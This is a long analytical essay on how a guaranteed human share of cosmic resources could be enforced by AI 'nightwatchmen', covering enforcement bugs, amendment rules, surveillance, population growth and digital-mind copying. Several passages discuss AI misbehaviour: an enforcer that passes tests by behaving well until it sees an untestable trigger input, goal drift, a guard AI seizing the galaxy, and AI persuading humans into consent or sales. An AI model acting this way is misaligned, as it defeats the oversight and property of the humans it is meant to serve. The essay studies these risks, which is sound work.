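Such a strict standard makes sense only for disasters that would spread everywhere. One candidate is vacuum decay, in which space would drop to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether it can happen. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that advanced technology could be used to trigger it deliberately. Toby Ord, quoted in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, points out that 100 billion settled star systems would accumulate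 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* concludes that a galaxy-ending disaster is almost inevitable without very widespread and effective government.

A human share would survive even if enforcement were much less reliable. If one nightwatchman in a million failed and its colony robbed only the humans nearby, humans would lose about a millionth of their property. They would lose more if rogue colonies could conquer their neighbours, but those neighbours would have their own nightwatchmen.

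### Mistakes in the code and bugs in the enforcer

An unbeatable enforcer makes any mistake in the code far more serious. If the code defined the human share by mass, for example, humanity could be left with thin gas, and a nightwatchman could enforce that allocation for billions of years. A code that protected property and contracts but did not limit sales would also enforce a sale that a clever AI had talked humans into. Forethought warns that a long code that is hard to change could stop moral and social progress, while a short one that is easy to change could lead people to evade or rewrite it.

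A reader who commented on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests looking for mistakes before anyone leaves the Solar System by giving people ten times more resources, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating. Going from humanity's present energy use to the full output of the Sun would take about 13 such steps. This would expose many ordinary loopholes, but not the ones that depend on distances of millions of light-years.

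Even if the code is right, the nightwatchmen that enforce it may have bugs. If they all had the same design, one hidden flaw could affect every one of them, and each would already hold decisive power in its colony. Forethought suggests building several different designs to enforce the same code, but notes that this raises the chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that humans lose their entire share. With 100 designs, each guarding 1% of the territory, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flawed design loses humans only 1% of their share. The average loss is the same. Someone with saturating value would much prefer the 100 designs, because losing 1% of a vast share hardly matters. But one flawed design could be enough to let vacuum decay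 destroy everything, so a single design is far safer against that threat. No one number of designs is therefore best for a nightwatchman that has to prevent both kinds of harm.

Different systems could also check one another within a single colony. The alignment researcher's peacekeeping plan mentions an arrangement like the branches of the US government, where one AI decides what to do, another confirms that the decision is within the first AI's powers, and another carries it out. This would catch errors the systems make independently, but it would not help if all three had learned the same wrong goal from the same training.

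Drift becomes harder to prevent if the enforcer has to improve itself. An AI that never changed could keep using the same tests forever, but inhabitants who invented better AI would eventually overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving the AI in small steps, with many copies of the old system checking each slightly stronger new one. They also note that a disloyal AI could defeat such tests by behaving well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody had yet factored. Supervisors could watch the AI closely whenever such an input appeared, or read its intentions from its internal workings if they knew how.

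### Who may amend the code

Every nightwatchman accepts updates from legitimate authorities, so anyone who became a legitimate authority could gain control of all the colonies within range. Forethought mentions a vote by everyone but doesn't specify who would be included. If digital minds have equal votes, humans lose control of the code as soon as the digital minds outnumber them. If only humans vote, 8.2 billion people could impose rules on a vastly larger population of digital minds, which might have good reason to resist.

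The peacekeeping plan would require agreement among the world's major powers but would not name them. A code that gave the United States and China permanent vetoes could leave them in charge long after either country mattered, much as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power. But if the code does not name the powers, someone must decide who they are. Under the plan, a panel of humans or AI systems could settle unclear points, or the AI could be instructed to work out what such a panel would have agreed.

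If two governments on Earth both claim to be the legitimate authority and send out contradictory amendments, a nightwatchman millions of light-years away cannot find out in time which claim is genuine. It would need a rule written in advance, such as ignoring all updates during a dispute.

A clause that nobody could amend without human consent would protect the share better. Humans would still need a safe way to give or refuse consent, because an AI that needed their agreement might try to persuade them to give it. One reader of the peacekeeping plan worries about this kind of AI-driven propaganda, which an AI focused mainly on war and weapons might overlook. Another points out that banning war changes every later negotiation, since each side's demands would depend on what happened if talks failed. If humans kept their share until they agreed to something else, they would start from a strong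 position, but if all unclaimed space stayed unclaimed until everyone agreed, the most patient party would have the advantage.

### Surveillance inside the human share

Forethought's plan would put a nightwatchman in every inhabited star system, including those in galaxies owned by humans, because humans could build a dangerous weapon or a hostile AI as easily as anyone else. The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site, though Forethought hopes it could leave ordinary life alone. Checks would have to be strict for acts such as triggering vacuum decay, where one violator would kill everyone. Forethought would allow looser checks for lesser rules, such as paying taxes, because a few violations would do little harm.

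Watching each person would take much more computing power. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI guard for each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's present annual output. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, and an AI economy would be much richer, so money would probably not limit surveillance for long.

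The galaxy without AGI that kh proposes would need especially close surveillance. Its enforcer only has to stop the inhabitants from building AGI, but it must succeed forever, and the inhabitants would go on making discoveries and might slowly become far more intelligent. In a footnote, kh accepts that the enforcer would plausibly have to stay more capable than them for all time. If so, people who chose this galaxy to live without powerful AI would still share it with an AI more powerful than all of them together.

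The enforcer would also have to make difficult judgments about what the ban covers. Someone might add small electronic parts to their brain over many years until the parts did most of the thinking. Allowing this could gradually let AGI in, but forbidding it could stop humans from becoming wiser in a way that kh would welcome. kh prefers to keep the wording loose and rely on the enforcer to interpret it well. The enforcer would then decide how far human minds may develop, even though it is supposed to take no part in human life.

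The AI guarding humanity's galaxy might also acquire interests of its own and take most of the galaxy for itself. kh mentions this objection and replies that anyone who trusts a self-improving AI to rule the universe cannot consistently fear that it would fail to control one guard in one galaxy. This reply works against people who have that trust, but the objection gives everyone else another reason to doubt that the galaxy would remain theirs.

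Forethought would not trust any present government with so much surveillance, because equipment for finding terrorists can also be used to find political opponents. Its support for the nightwatchmen similarly depends on whether people can build AI systems that provably do one narrow job and nothing else. It expects this to become possible eventually, but if it doesn't, Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchmen.

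### Whether enforcement can work if alignment fails

All these forms of enforcement need at least some AI systems that do what their designers intended, even though many people would want a guaranteed share as insurance against misaligned AI. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* wrote, "If AI is misaligned, obviously nobody gets anything." The peacekeeping plan assumes that developers have largely solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues write that if developers do not solve it in time, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world.

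The comment is too strong if "misaligned" includes an AI with a few decent preferences among many bad ones, since slight concern for humans might still save the Earth. But it is hard to rebut for a large share that depends on deliberate enforcement. Such a share helps only if developers fail to align AI fully but still make an enforcer that is loyal to a short code. If full alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and the enforcer also fails in 90% of those cases, the guarantee would rescue humans 5% of the time. The enforcer's failure rate in those cases could be high, because a training method that gives one AI the wrong goals may do the same to another.

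Making an enforcer loyal may be easier in some respects than fully aligning an AI. Finnveden and colleagues note that a lasting institution could use AI of roughly human ability, inspect it slowly and at great expense, and tolerate odd decisions in rare cases. But they assume that the institution is already dominant and can stop anyone from using unaligned rivals. An enforcer of human ability could not control a misaligned superintelligence that already existed.

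The order of events therefore matters. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, there is nobody to enforce the share. If it is trustworthy, it could protect humans by enforcing the share when someone later builds a misaligned AI, or when a colony's goals drift over millions of years.

Several misaligned AI systems with different goals might also jointly build an enforcer to guard the property of each, if they feared a war. Humans could benefit if the agreement included them, but the AI systems would need a reason to include them, and humans' bargaining power might secure them only a very small share. If the agreement excluded humans, the enforcer would uphold that exclusion as firmly as it would have protected their share.

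### Designing minds to consent

An AI enforcer that wants to guard humans, or a population of digital minds that wants humans to keep their share, wants this because someone designed it to. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this is fair to these minds. They first defend the human share by pointing out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the case for the share is stronger if the digital minds endorse it.

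The way designers obtain that endorsement may still be wrong. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to engineering sperm and eggs so that children could not feel otherwise. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and digital minds. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some set of goals. An engineered child might also suffer if the implanted respect conflicted with deeper desires, but designers might be able to give a digital mind a light preference for respecting humans that caused no such conflict and left it free to pursue its own projects.

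These replies deal better with suffering than with consent. Forethought's *Better Futures* warns that people could design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy their servitude, even though it is bad. Many past injustices ended partly because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Minds built to approve of their position would never do so, and their approval would not be evidence that the position was fair. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that a dictator with such a population would hardly need surveillance.

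The human share would restrict digital minds less than servitude would, since they would leave 0.01% of resources alone and have the other 99.99% for themselves. A partial test of its fairness would be to explain the arrangement to digital minds that were not designed to prefer it and see whether they thought it reasonable. If most of them did, designing other minds to prefer it would only make a fair agreement more stable. If most refused, the consent of minds designed to prefer it would do little to justify the arrangement.

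The AI systems that enforce the share may have the strongest complaint about the arrangement. A nightwatchman could be on duty for more than 100 billion years, and the methods for preventing drift include resetting minds, deceiving them in tests and reading their thoughts. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. Designers could try to build enforcers that were not conscious, but they would first need a reliable way to tell whether a machine was conscious.

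## Population growth inside a fixed share

An AI enforcer could keep humanity's share intact for billions of years while the people living on it grew poorer. If the share stays the same size and the number of humans doubles, each person has half as much. The English economist Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In a Malthusian squeeze, claimants multiply faster than resources, so resources per person fall towards bare subsistence. Humans could cause a squeeze by having many children, and AI systems could cause one by copying themselves and bidding up the prices of things humans need to buy.

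### How long a share lasts

Suppose humans own a fraction s of all resources R, and each person needs an amount r. A population that starts at P and grows at a steady rate g will number P × e^(gt) after t years. It will need the whole share when its total requirement, rP × e^(gt), equals sR. That happens after

T = ln(sR / rP) / g.

Ten kilowatts is a reasonable figure for r. It is about four times what an average person uses today, and roughly the sunlight needed to grow one person's food if crops store 1% of the light that reaches them. At 10 kilowatts each, the Sun could support 3.8 × 10²² people, or 4.6 trillion times the present 8.2 billion. Growth of 1% a year would produce that many people in about 2,900 years.

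| Human share | People it supports at 10 kilowatts each | Doublings from 8.2 billion | Years at 1% growth | Years at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹³ | 11 | 780 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 29 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²² | 42 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 0.01% of all reachable stars | 1.5 × 10³⁹ | 97 | 6,700 | 67,000 |
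| All reachable stars | 1.5 × 10⁴³ | 111 | 7,700 | 77,000 |

The last two rows treat every star as a copy of the Sun and ignore the time it takes to get there.

Because of the logarithm, a much smaller share brings the date forward by surprisingly little. Reducing s from 100% to 0.01% shortens the time by ln(10,000) / g, or about 920 years at 1% annual growth, whether humans would otherwise have had one star or all of them. This is about 13 doublings at any growth rate. Digital minds that doubled every day would need 13 days, provided they had the hardware.

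The growth rate matters far more than the size of the share. One star would last 29,000 years if the population grew 0.1% a year, while every star within reach would last less than 8,000 years at 1%. People who wanted their distant descendants to be well off would therefore gain more from slower growth than from a larger share.

Living more frugally has only a small effect. If each person used only 100 watts, about what a human body uses, the date would come 460 years later at 1% population growth. Rising standards of living have a larger effect. If use per person also grew by 1% a year, total use would grow by 2% and one star would be enough for only about 1,450 years.

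Most people who lived before the shortage would notice nothing wrong. At 1% annual population growth, each person would still have 2.7 times the required amount a century before the share ran short.

### The speed of light as a limit on growth

A fractional share grows as AI systems settle more space, which could postpone the shortage. But nobody can settle space faster than light. Settlers who left the Earth in every direction at the speed of light would after t years occupy a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume is proportional to t³, so the resources inside it grow at a yearly rate of at most

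3t² / t³ = 3 / t.

The territory grows by 1% a year after 300 years of expansion, 0.1% after 3,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. If a population doubled every year, new territory would stop keeping pace with it after little more than four years.

A population can exceed this rate for a while if it starts with a lot of unused space. Near the Sun there are about four stars in every 1,000 cubic light years. If that density held everywhere and every star were as bright as the Sun, a human population growing by 1% a year would need more than 0.01% of the resources inside the sphere after about 4,100 years, and all of them after about 5,100 years. The table's figures of 6,700 and 7,700 years are impossible because most of the stars included in them would still be out of reach.

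Even the lower figures are optimistic. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so a sphere more than a few thousand light years across contains mostly empty space above and below it. Beyond that size, the number of stars within reach grows more like t² than t³. Ships would also travel more slowly than light, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops new territory from coming within range.

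### What growth does to a finite stock

Unlike sunlight, a stock of fuel can be saved for later, so each joule spent now is unavailable to someone in the future. If the stock holds E joules and a person uses e joules a year, it can support

E / e person-years,

however people arrange their lives. They can have a small population for a long time or a large one for a short time.

The deuterium in the Earth's oceans could supply 10 kilowatts per person for about 5 × 10¹⁹ person-years, based on Drescher's estimate of its energy. That would last a constant population of 8.2 billion more than 6 billion years. If the population grew by 1% a year instead, the fuel would run out in about 1,800 years. Half of it would be used in the last 70 years, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ people would be left without fuel.

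Someone who values only the total amount of human life might not care which of these two histories happens, but the people alive at the end of the shorter one would.

### Population forecasts

None of this matters if the human population stops growing. The United Nations (2024), in *UN projects world population to peak within this century*, expected the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, UN demographers put the probability of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Buchholz (2026) was still using these projections in July 2026 in *Global population growth is slowing*, which gave 2084 as the year of the peak.

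The main cause is falling fertility. Fertility, the average number of children a woman has over her life, fell worldwide from 5 in 1950 to 2.24 by 2025. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that it will drop below 2.1 around 2050. In a country where few children die, 2.1 is the replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before.

More recent work suggests a much earlier peak. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) concludes that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. The study covers 236 countries since 1950 and separates the worldwide fertility trend from each country's own. The country trends now account for the decline, and 219 of them point downwards, with none levelling off. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde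 and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN's date. In 37 countries with recent data, there were 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

The difference between 9 and 10.3 billion people hardly changes how long a share of the Sun would last, but the direction of population growth after the peak could change it enormously. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would make the population shrink, perhaps quickly. The think tank AEI cites a calculation by Spears and colleagues that if fertility settled at 1.2 children per woman, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. If each of those 26 billion people lived for 80 years and used 10 kilowatts, together they would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in two thousandths of a second.

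A population like that would never run short of sunlight, but it might die out. With 30-year generations and 1.2 children per woman, it would fall below a million in about 500 years. Geruso and Spears worry that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

Nobody can confidently extend these forecasts over thousands of years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no economic force that would push fertility back to 2.1 children per woman, but they accept that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter the trend. A guaranteed share might also alter it, since parents with robots and trillions of watts would no longer have to worry about the cost of a third child.

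### Whether large families inherit the future

The main reason to expect population growth to return is that people from large families tend to have more children themselves. If this tendency passes reliably from parent to child, a larger share of each generation will want large families, and average fertility should eventually rise.

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) added this effect to the UN's forecasting method. It relied on studies of twins and families, which generally attribute 20% to 40% of the variation in fertility within rich countries to genes. The pattern appears in Danish data on people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8% who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1% of the children born to that cohort by the end of 1994.

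In the model, fertility moves towards the average family size that children experience, which is larger than the average number of children per woman. A family of six contributes six children to that average, whereas a woman with no children contributes none. If f is average fertility and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in, the change in one generation is

Δf = h² × (θ − f),

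where h² is the heritability, meaning the part of the variation that comes from genes. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and spread family sizes according to a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. For that distribution θ always equals f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, however high or low it already is.

This change raised the median forecast of world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the forecast population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. The forecast for European fertility reached 2.46. If fertility stayed at that level, with 30-year generations, the population would grow by about 0.5% a year and could fill the Sun's capacity in roughly 5,500 years. Growth of 1% a year would require about 2.8 children per woman.

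The forecast started from UN data that now look too high, and an earlier prediction based on the same idea has fared badly. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. The country trends in *Terra Incognita* show no such return. A slower effect is still possible, since 14 years is only half a generation.

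In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make the more general objection that a group with higher fertility than others may still be below replacement. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women they examined. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

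Children may also leave the group. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and a fraction p of those daughters adopt the same way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1.

Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which daughters can move between high and low fertility. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom also have high fertility. Other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. The whole population then shrinks by about 1.3% per generation in the long run. But if 85% of high-fertility women's daughters also had high fertility, the population would grow by about 4% per generation, or 0.13% a year, and could fill the Sun's capacity in some 23,000 years. Whether the population ever outgrows its resources therefore depends on a small difference in how many children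 follow their parents.

The economist Robin Hanson compares the two sides in *How Long Will Population Fall?*. Collins and Page assume that, apart from the effect of inheritance, fertility will soon level off slightly below replacement. If other causes push it far below that level, selection would have to offset a much larger decline. In *Future Fertility*, Hanson argues that people cannot predict their descendants' wishes by examining their own. Some people who never wanted children find in middle age that they do, and low fertility in rich countries is not a habit that evolution would have favoured.

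The evidence of the last few decades supports those who expect decline. Over thousands of years, the selection argument becomes harder to dismiss, because it needs only one group that keeps growing and whose children stay in it. Even a group too small to affect present forecasts could determine whether a share lasts. If such a group made up one person in 10,000 today and grew by 1% a year while everyone else only replaced themselves, the shortage would come ln(10,000) / 0.01, or about 920, years later than if everyone grew at 1%. Humans would lose the same length of time by accepting a 0.01% share.

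### A population that does not age

Medicine that stopped ageing would remove most deaths, so the population could grow even with low fertility. But it would not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose nobody dies and each woman has f children in total, however long she lives. A starting population of P people has Pf/2 children, who in turn have P(f/2)² children, and so on. If f is below 2, each generation is smaller than the last and the total approaches

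P + P(f/2) + P(f/2)² + … = P / (1 − f/2).

At f = 1.5, the total is four times the starting population, or about 33 billion. It is 2.5 times at f = 1.2, ten times at f = 1.8 and 20 times at f = 1.9. At 10 kilowatts each, 20 times the present population would need about four trillionths of the Sun's output. For today's population, the formula slightly overstates the total because many people in P have already had their children.

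If f were exactly 2, the population would grow by 8.2 billion every generation. This growth is linear, and with 30-year generations it would take more than 100 trillion years to reach the Sun's capacity, long after the Sun has burned out. Growth becomes exponential only if f exceeds 2, or if accidents are rare and people go on having children throughout very long lives.

That last condition could easily arise. One child per century seems like extremely low fertility, but a woman who kept to that rate would have ten children over 1,000 years. If half of the population were women who did this and nobody died, the population would grow by 0.5% a year and need the Sun's whole output in about 5,800 years. Fertility figures for people who live for 80 years are therefore a poor guide to population growth among people who might live for 8,000.

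### The squeeze from multiplying AI systems

AI systems could make humans poorer even if the human population never grew. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, businesses would keep building digital minds and the hardware for them as long as each new mind earned more than it cost to run. More minds would compete for the same work, while energy and materials became scarce. Wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom draw on Hanson's work on economic growth with machine intelligence and on a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

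A human could not live on such a wage. In Shulman and Bostrom's example of a digital mind that needs 1/120 as much energy as a human, a year's work at the same wage would support a person for about three days. Older digital minds would also earn too little to survive. Owners would delete a mind that earned less than a newer one could on the same hardware, and might do so very often, since a replacement would start work immediately. A copied human mind that refused to be redesigned might soon earn too little to cover its running costs.

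A basic income shared equally among all minds would not solve this. Suppose it came from a fixed supply of energy that at first gave each of 8.2 billion humans 100 times what they needed, and that a million digital minds then gained the right to an equal payment. After the digital population doubled about 20 times, the payment would only just cover a human's needs. After seven more doublings, it would only just cover a digital mind's needs. At one doubling a day, the whole process would take less than four weeks. Shulman and Bostrom note that dividing the money according to how much each mind would benefit would be no better for humans, because the same payment could support a human for a day or a digital mind for a year.

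The objections to the selection argument are much weaker for digital minds than for humans, because children often reject their parents' way of life, while a copy has all the preferences of the original. If a digital mind copies itself once a year and 99.9% of the resulting minds keep the habit, the number of minds with the habit is multiplied each year by p × F = 0.999 × 2 = 1.998, far above the value of 1 that separates growth from decline.

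Limiting the number of AI systems might not be enough to keep resources cheap. A digital mind can use more hardware to think faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling its speed would at first take only about twice as much hardware. A constant population that kept speeding up could increase its energy demand almost as quickly as one that kept copying itself.

At first, while AI systems were still covering the Solar System with solar collectors, the energy supply could grow as fast as demand, and everyone could become richer. Once they had used up the nearby resources, supply would grow more slowly, because territory can expand at a rate of at most 3 / t. A population trying to double every month would then face a supply that took centuries or millennia to double, and the price of energy and land would rise until some minds could no longer afford to run.

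A single ruling AI could stop digital minds from multiplying until they live at subsistence. A supermajority of digital minds that wanted good lives for themselves could do the same. Shulman and Bostrom describe what happens if the production of minds continues until wages equal costs, which need not happen under every form of government. There is no direct evidence about which outcome is more likely, because no economy has had workers that can be copied.

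### A share in kind and an income in money

Human population growth and AI population growth call for different kinds of protection. If humans own physical resources, AI population growth doesn't reduce the amount each human has, but humans who receive money have to compete with AI systems for whatever they buy.

Suppose each human owns a 10-kilowatt power supply and the land, water and materials needed to use it, and the number of AI systems then grows until energy costs 1,000 times as much as before relative to machine-made goods. Each human still has 10 kilowatts and is now richer, because selling one kilowatt would pay for 1,000 times as many of those goods. Someone with a fixed sum of money could buy only a thousandth as much energy.

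An ordinary adjustment for inflation may not help. Suppose a human pension rises with the average price of everything the economy buys, and the things humans need make up 1% of that spending. If those things become 50 times more expensive while all other prices fall by half, the average changes to

0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995

of its earlier level. The pension would barely change either. But a person who used to spend a fifth of it on food, water, housing and power would now need ten times the whole pension to buy the same amount.

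A money income could protect humans if it followed the price of a fixed list of necessities, such as 10 kilowatts of power, a given area of land, and enough food and water. It would then buy the same things at any price, as long as somebody was able and willing to pay the income. An income set at a fixed percentage of all spending on energy would also work if the price of energy rose only because buyers had more money, since it would still buy the same percentage of the supply.

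| What each human receives | What happens to the human's energy supply when AI systems bid up its price |
|---|---|
| A wage for work that digital minds can also do | Falls towards the needs of a digital mind |
| A fixed sum of money | Falls as fast as the price rises |
| An equal payment to every human and digital mind, from a fixed supply | Falls towards the needs of a digital mind |
| An income tied to the price of fixed necessities | Stays the same if the payer keeps paying |
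| A fixed amount of energy | Stays the same |
| A fixed fraction of all energy | Stays the same or grows with the supply |

The last two rows describe each person's holding if the number of humans stays constant. If the population doubles, a fixed share for humanity provides half as much per person, whatever form the share takes. Owning resources directly protects people from competition outside the share but not from population growth inside it. If the share also admits digital minds, they would dilute it in the same way and could double 13 times before humans had time to respond, so the share's safety would depend heavily on the rules for births and copying.

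Owning scarce resources would also make humans a more tempting target. If AI systems had multiplied until they could barely pay for their own electricity, many of them would face deletion while humans used far more energy than they needed to survive. Those AI systems would have a much stronger claim to some of that energy than if everyone had plenty. An enforcer would have to defend the human share against AI systems that needed the energy to survive as well as those that only wanted more.

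## Who owns the share: births, copies and sales

A rule that reserves 0.01% of all resources for humanity does not specify what each person gets. Who owns the share determines who loses when a child is born, when someone copies their mind, or when a rich buyer offers a poor person cash for their stars.

### Common ownership, equal portions and existing wealth

Under common ownership, an institution holds the whole share, members vote on how to use it, and each has the same right to its income. Alaska does this on a small scale, investing part of its oil revenue and paying almost every resident, children included, the same dividend each year. Residents can't sell their place in the scheme, and a new baby gets one automatically. For a share of 400,000 galaxies, the danger is that a single institution controls all of it. If an AI won over the institution's voters or officials, it could direct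 the whole share without formally taking any of it.

Equal individual portions would reduce this danger, because an AI would have to win over owners one at a time. Each living person would get 4.9 million stars to use as they chose. But if people alive today divide up everything, a child born tomorrow gets nothing unless someone gives up part of their portion.

Portions could also follow existing wealth, as they would if property law stayed in force. Suppose the richest 1% own 40% of everything and the poorest half own 2%, which is close to the world's present distribution. Someone in the richest 1% would then get, on average, 1,000 times as many stars as someone in the poorest half.

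| | Common ownership | Equal portions | Portions by existing wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the richest 1% | one vote and an equal income | 4.9 million stars | 195 million stars |
| Average for the poorest half | one vote and an equal income | 4.9 million stars | 195,000 stars |
| A child born later | one vote and an equal income | depends on the rule for births | depends on the parents' wealth |

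Even 195,000 stars is an enormous fortune. An owner for whom extra stars eventually add almost no value might see little difference between 195,000 and 195 million, while an owner who values every star equally would consider the smaller share worth a thousandth as much.

### People who could claim a portion

The simplest list of claimants is everyone alive on a chosen date. It has about 8.2 billion names and can't grow. But about 360,000 babies are born every day, so one child could get a share while another born hours later got none, and all later generations would depend on what their parents left them. Including descendants removes this arbitrary cutoff but makes the list open-ended.

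Moravec would have made anyone who enhanced themselves far beyond normal human limits give up the pension and the right to live on Earth. Such a rule needs a boundary, and if people could lose 4.9 million stars by getting a memory implant, they would refuse useful treatments or hide them. It would be simpler to let people keep one share whatever they did to their bodies, with nothing extra for a larger mind. Some owners might then become as capable as a superintelligence, and their neighbours would need protection from them too.

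Copied human minds have a strong claim to equal treatment under two principles that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. The first holds that beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on brains or computers. The second holds that how such beings came into existence makes no difference to their moral status either. Someone who moved from a body to a computer would therefore have a good case for keeping their share.

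Equal moral status doesn't settle how many portions there should be, however. A visitor to Alaska matters as much as a resident but gets no dividend. Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy might be either a new person or a second instance of the same one. If copies are all the same person, they should presumably share one portion, but if each is a new person, each could ask for its own. A rule that copying never creates a new portion would avoid having to decide which view is right, though a copy that had lived separately for a century might reasonably object.

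It is harder to justify excluding digital minds that were never human. Shulman and Bostrom consider several possible grounds:

- **Power.** Some theories base justice on what the parties would agree to, so humans could claim a large share if they were strong when they made the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing claims on bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". It would also give humans very little once they were weak.
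- **Membership.** Communities may be entitled to favour their own members, as states do when they provide more welfare to citizens than to poorer foreigners. People have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.
- **Social ties.** People might owe more to those who share their daily lives. But this would include AI systems that work as advisers and assistants, who may be closer to someone than human strangers on the other side of the world.

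None of these clearly applies to all humans and only humans. A separate human share is easier to defend as a compromise that gives digital minds the other 99.99% than on the grounds that humans matter more.

### An equal income open to copies

The need for some limit on claimants is easiest to see when the share is paid as an income. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and five colleagues published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario includes a "citizen's dividend" tied to the supply of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

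Even a dividend this large would soon be too small to live on if copies of digital minds could claim it from the same fund. Suppose 8.2 billion humans each need $2,000 a year to survive, and the number of digital minds with the same entitlement starts at one and doubles every day. The payment would fall from $1.6 million to less than $2,000 after 43 doublings, or about six weeks. The scenario's dividend doubles roughly every four months, so it would grow by only about 28% in that time. The scenario doesn't propose opening the dividend to digital minds.

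### Bonds, permits and divided votes

Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that would be acceptable if humans could reproduce as quickly as software. They imagine people pouring garden waste into a machine that produces a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a household would have about 105,000 children a year. Those children could claim $168 billion at the scenario's highest dividend. Human societies would surely change the law before long. If people would accept a restriction on themselves in that situation, imposing it on digital minds may also be acceptable.

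One possible restriction is to require parents to post a bond before creating a child or a copy, setting aside enough to meet its needs. This would protect public funds but would hardly slow a rich parent. A portion of 4.9 million stars could support about 2 × 10²⁹ people at 10 kilowatts each, so its owner could post bonds for a vast population. But when the portion ran out, only that owner's family would have to stop growing.

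The bond rule would also have to specify how long a life the bond must fund. Businesses may delete digital minds soon after creating them, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying so early could give a mind an especially strong claim to resources. A company could meet the rule very cheaply if it had to fund only an hour of life, but it would create far fewer minds if it had to fund centuries.

Birth permits would control population size directly. A government could issue a fixed quota and divide it equally, or let people buy and sell permits. If accidents killed one person in 1,000 each year and nobody aged, keeping the population at 8.2 billion would allow 8.2 million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. With an equal division, a couple who pooled their permits could have one child every 500 years. Even if divided equally, the quota would severely restrict people who wanted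 families.

Under Shulman and Bostrom's rule that copies share one vote, a mind that made 1,023 copies of itself would have about a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. But a programmer could get around the rule by designing new minds that were not copies but always voted as the programmer wished. The rule would have to cover those minds too, and officials would need a way to distinguish them from children who simply agreed with their parents.

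The test of what humans would accept for themselves supports limits on creating new minds. It gives much weaker support for denying resources to minds that already exist, since they did not choose to be created. The test also applies to human births, because a population growing by 1% a year can exhaust a fixed share within several thousand years. A society that required permits for creating digital minds because their numbers grow could hardly exempt human families forever.

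### Who bears the cost of a child

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. If newcomers have the same right, more births mean less for each person. In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argued that justice may require a tax on parents if births make everyone else poorer, because parents choose to have a child and their neighbours don't. They also argued that parents whose children benefit other people may still have no right to a subsidy.

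Suppose everyone has 4.9 million stars and one couple has a child. If the birth dilutes every portion equally, the child gets almost 4.9 million stars. The parents together lose about a thousandth of one star, and everybody else supplies the rest. If the child's portion comes only from the parents, the three divide 9.8 million stars equally and get about 3.3 million each, so each parent gives up about 1.6 million.

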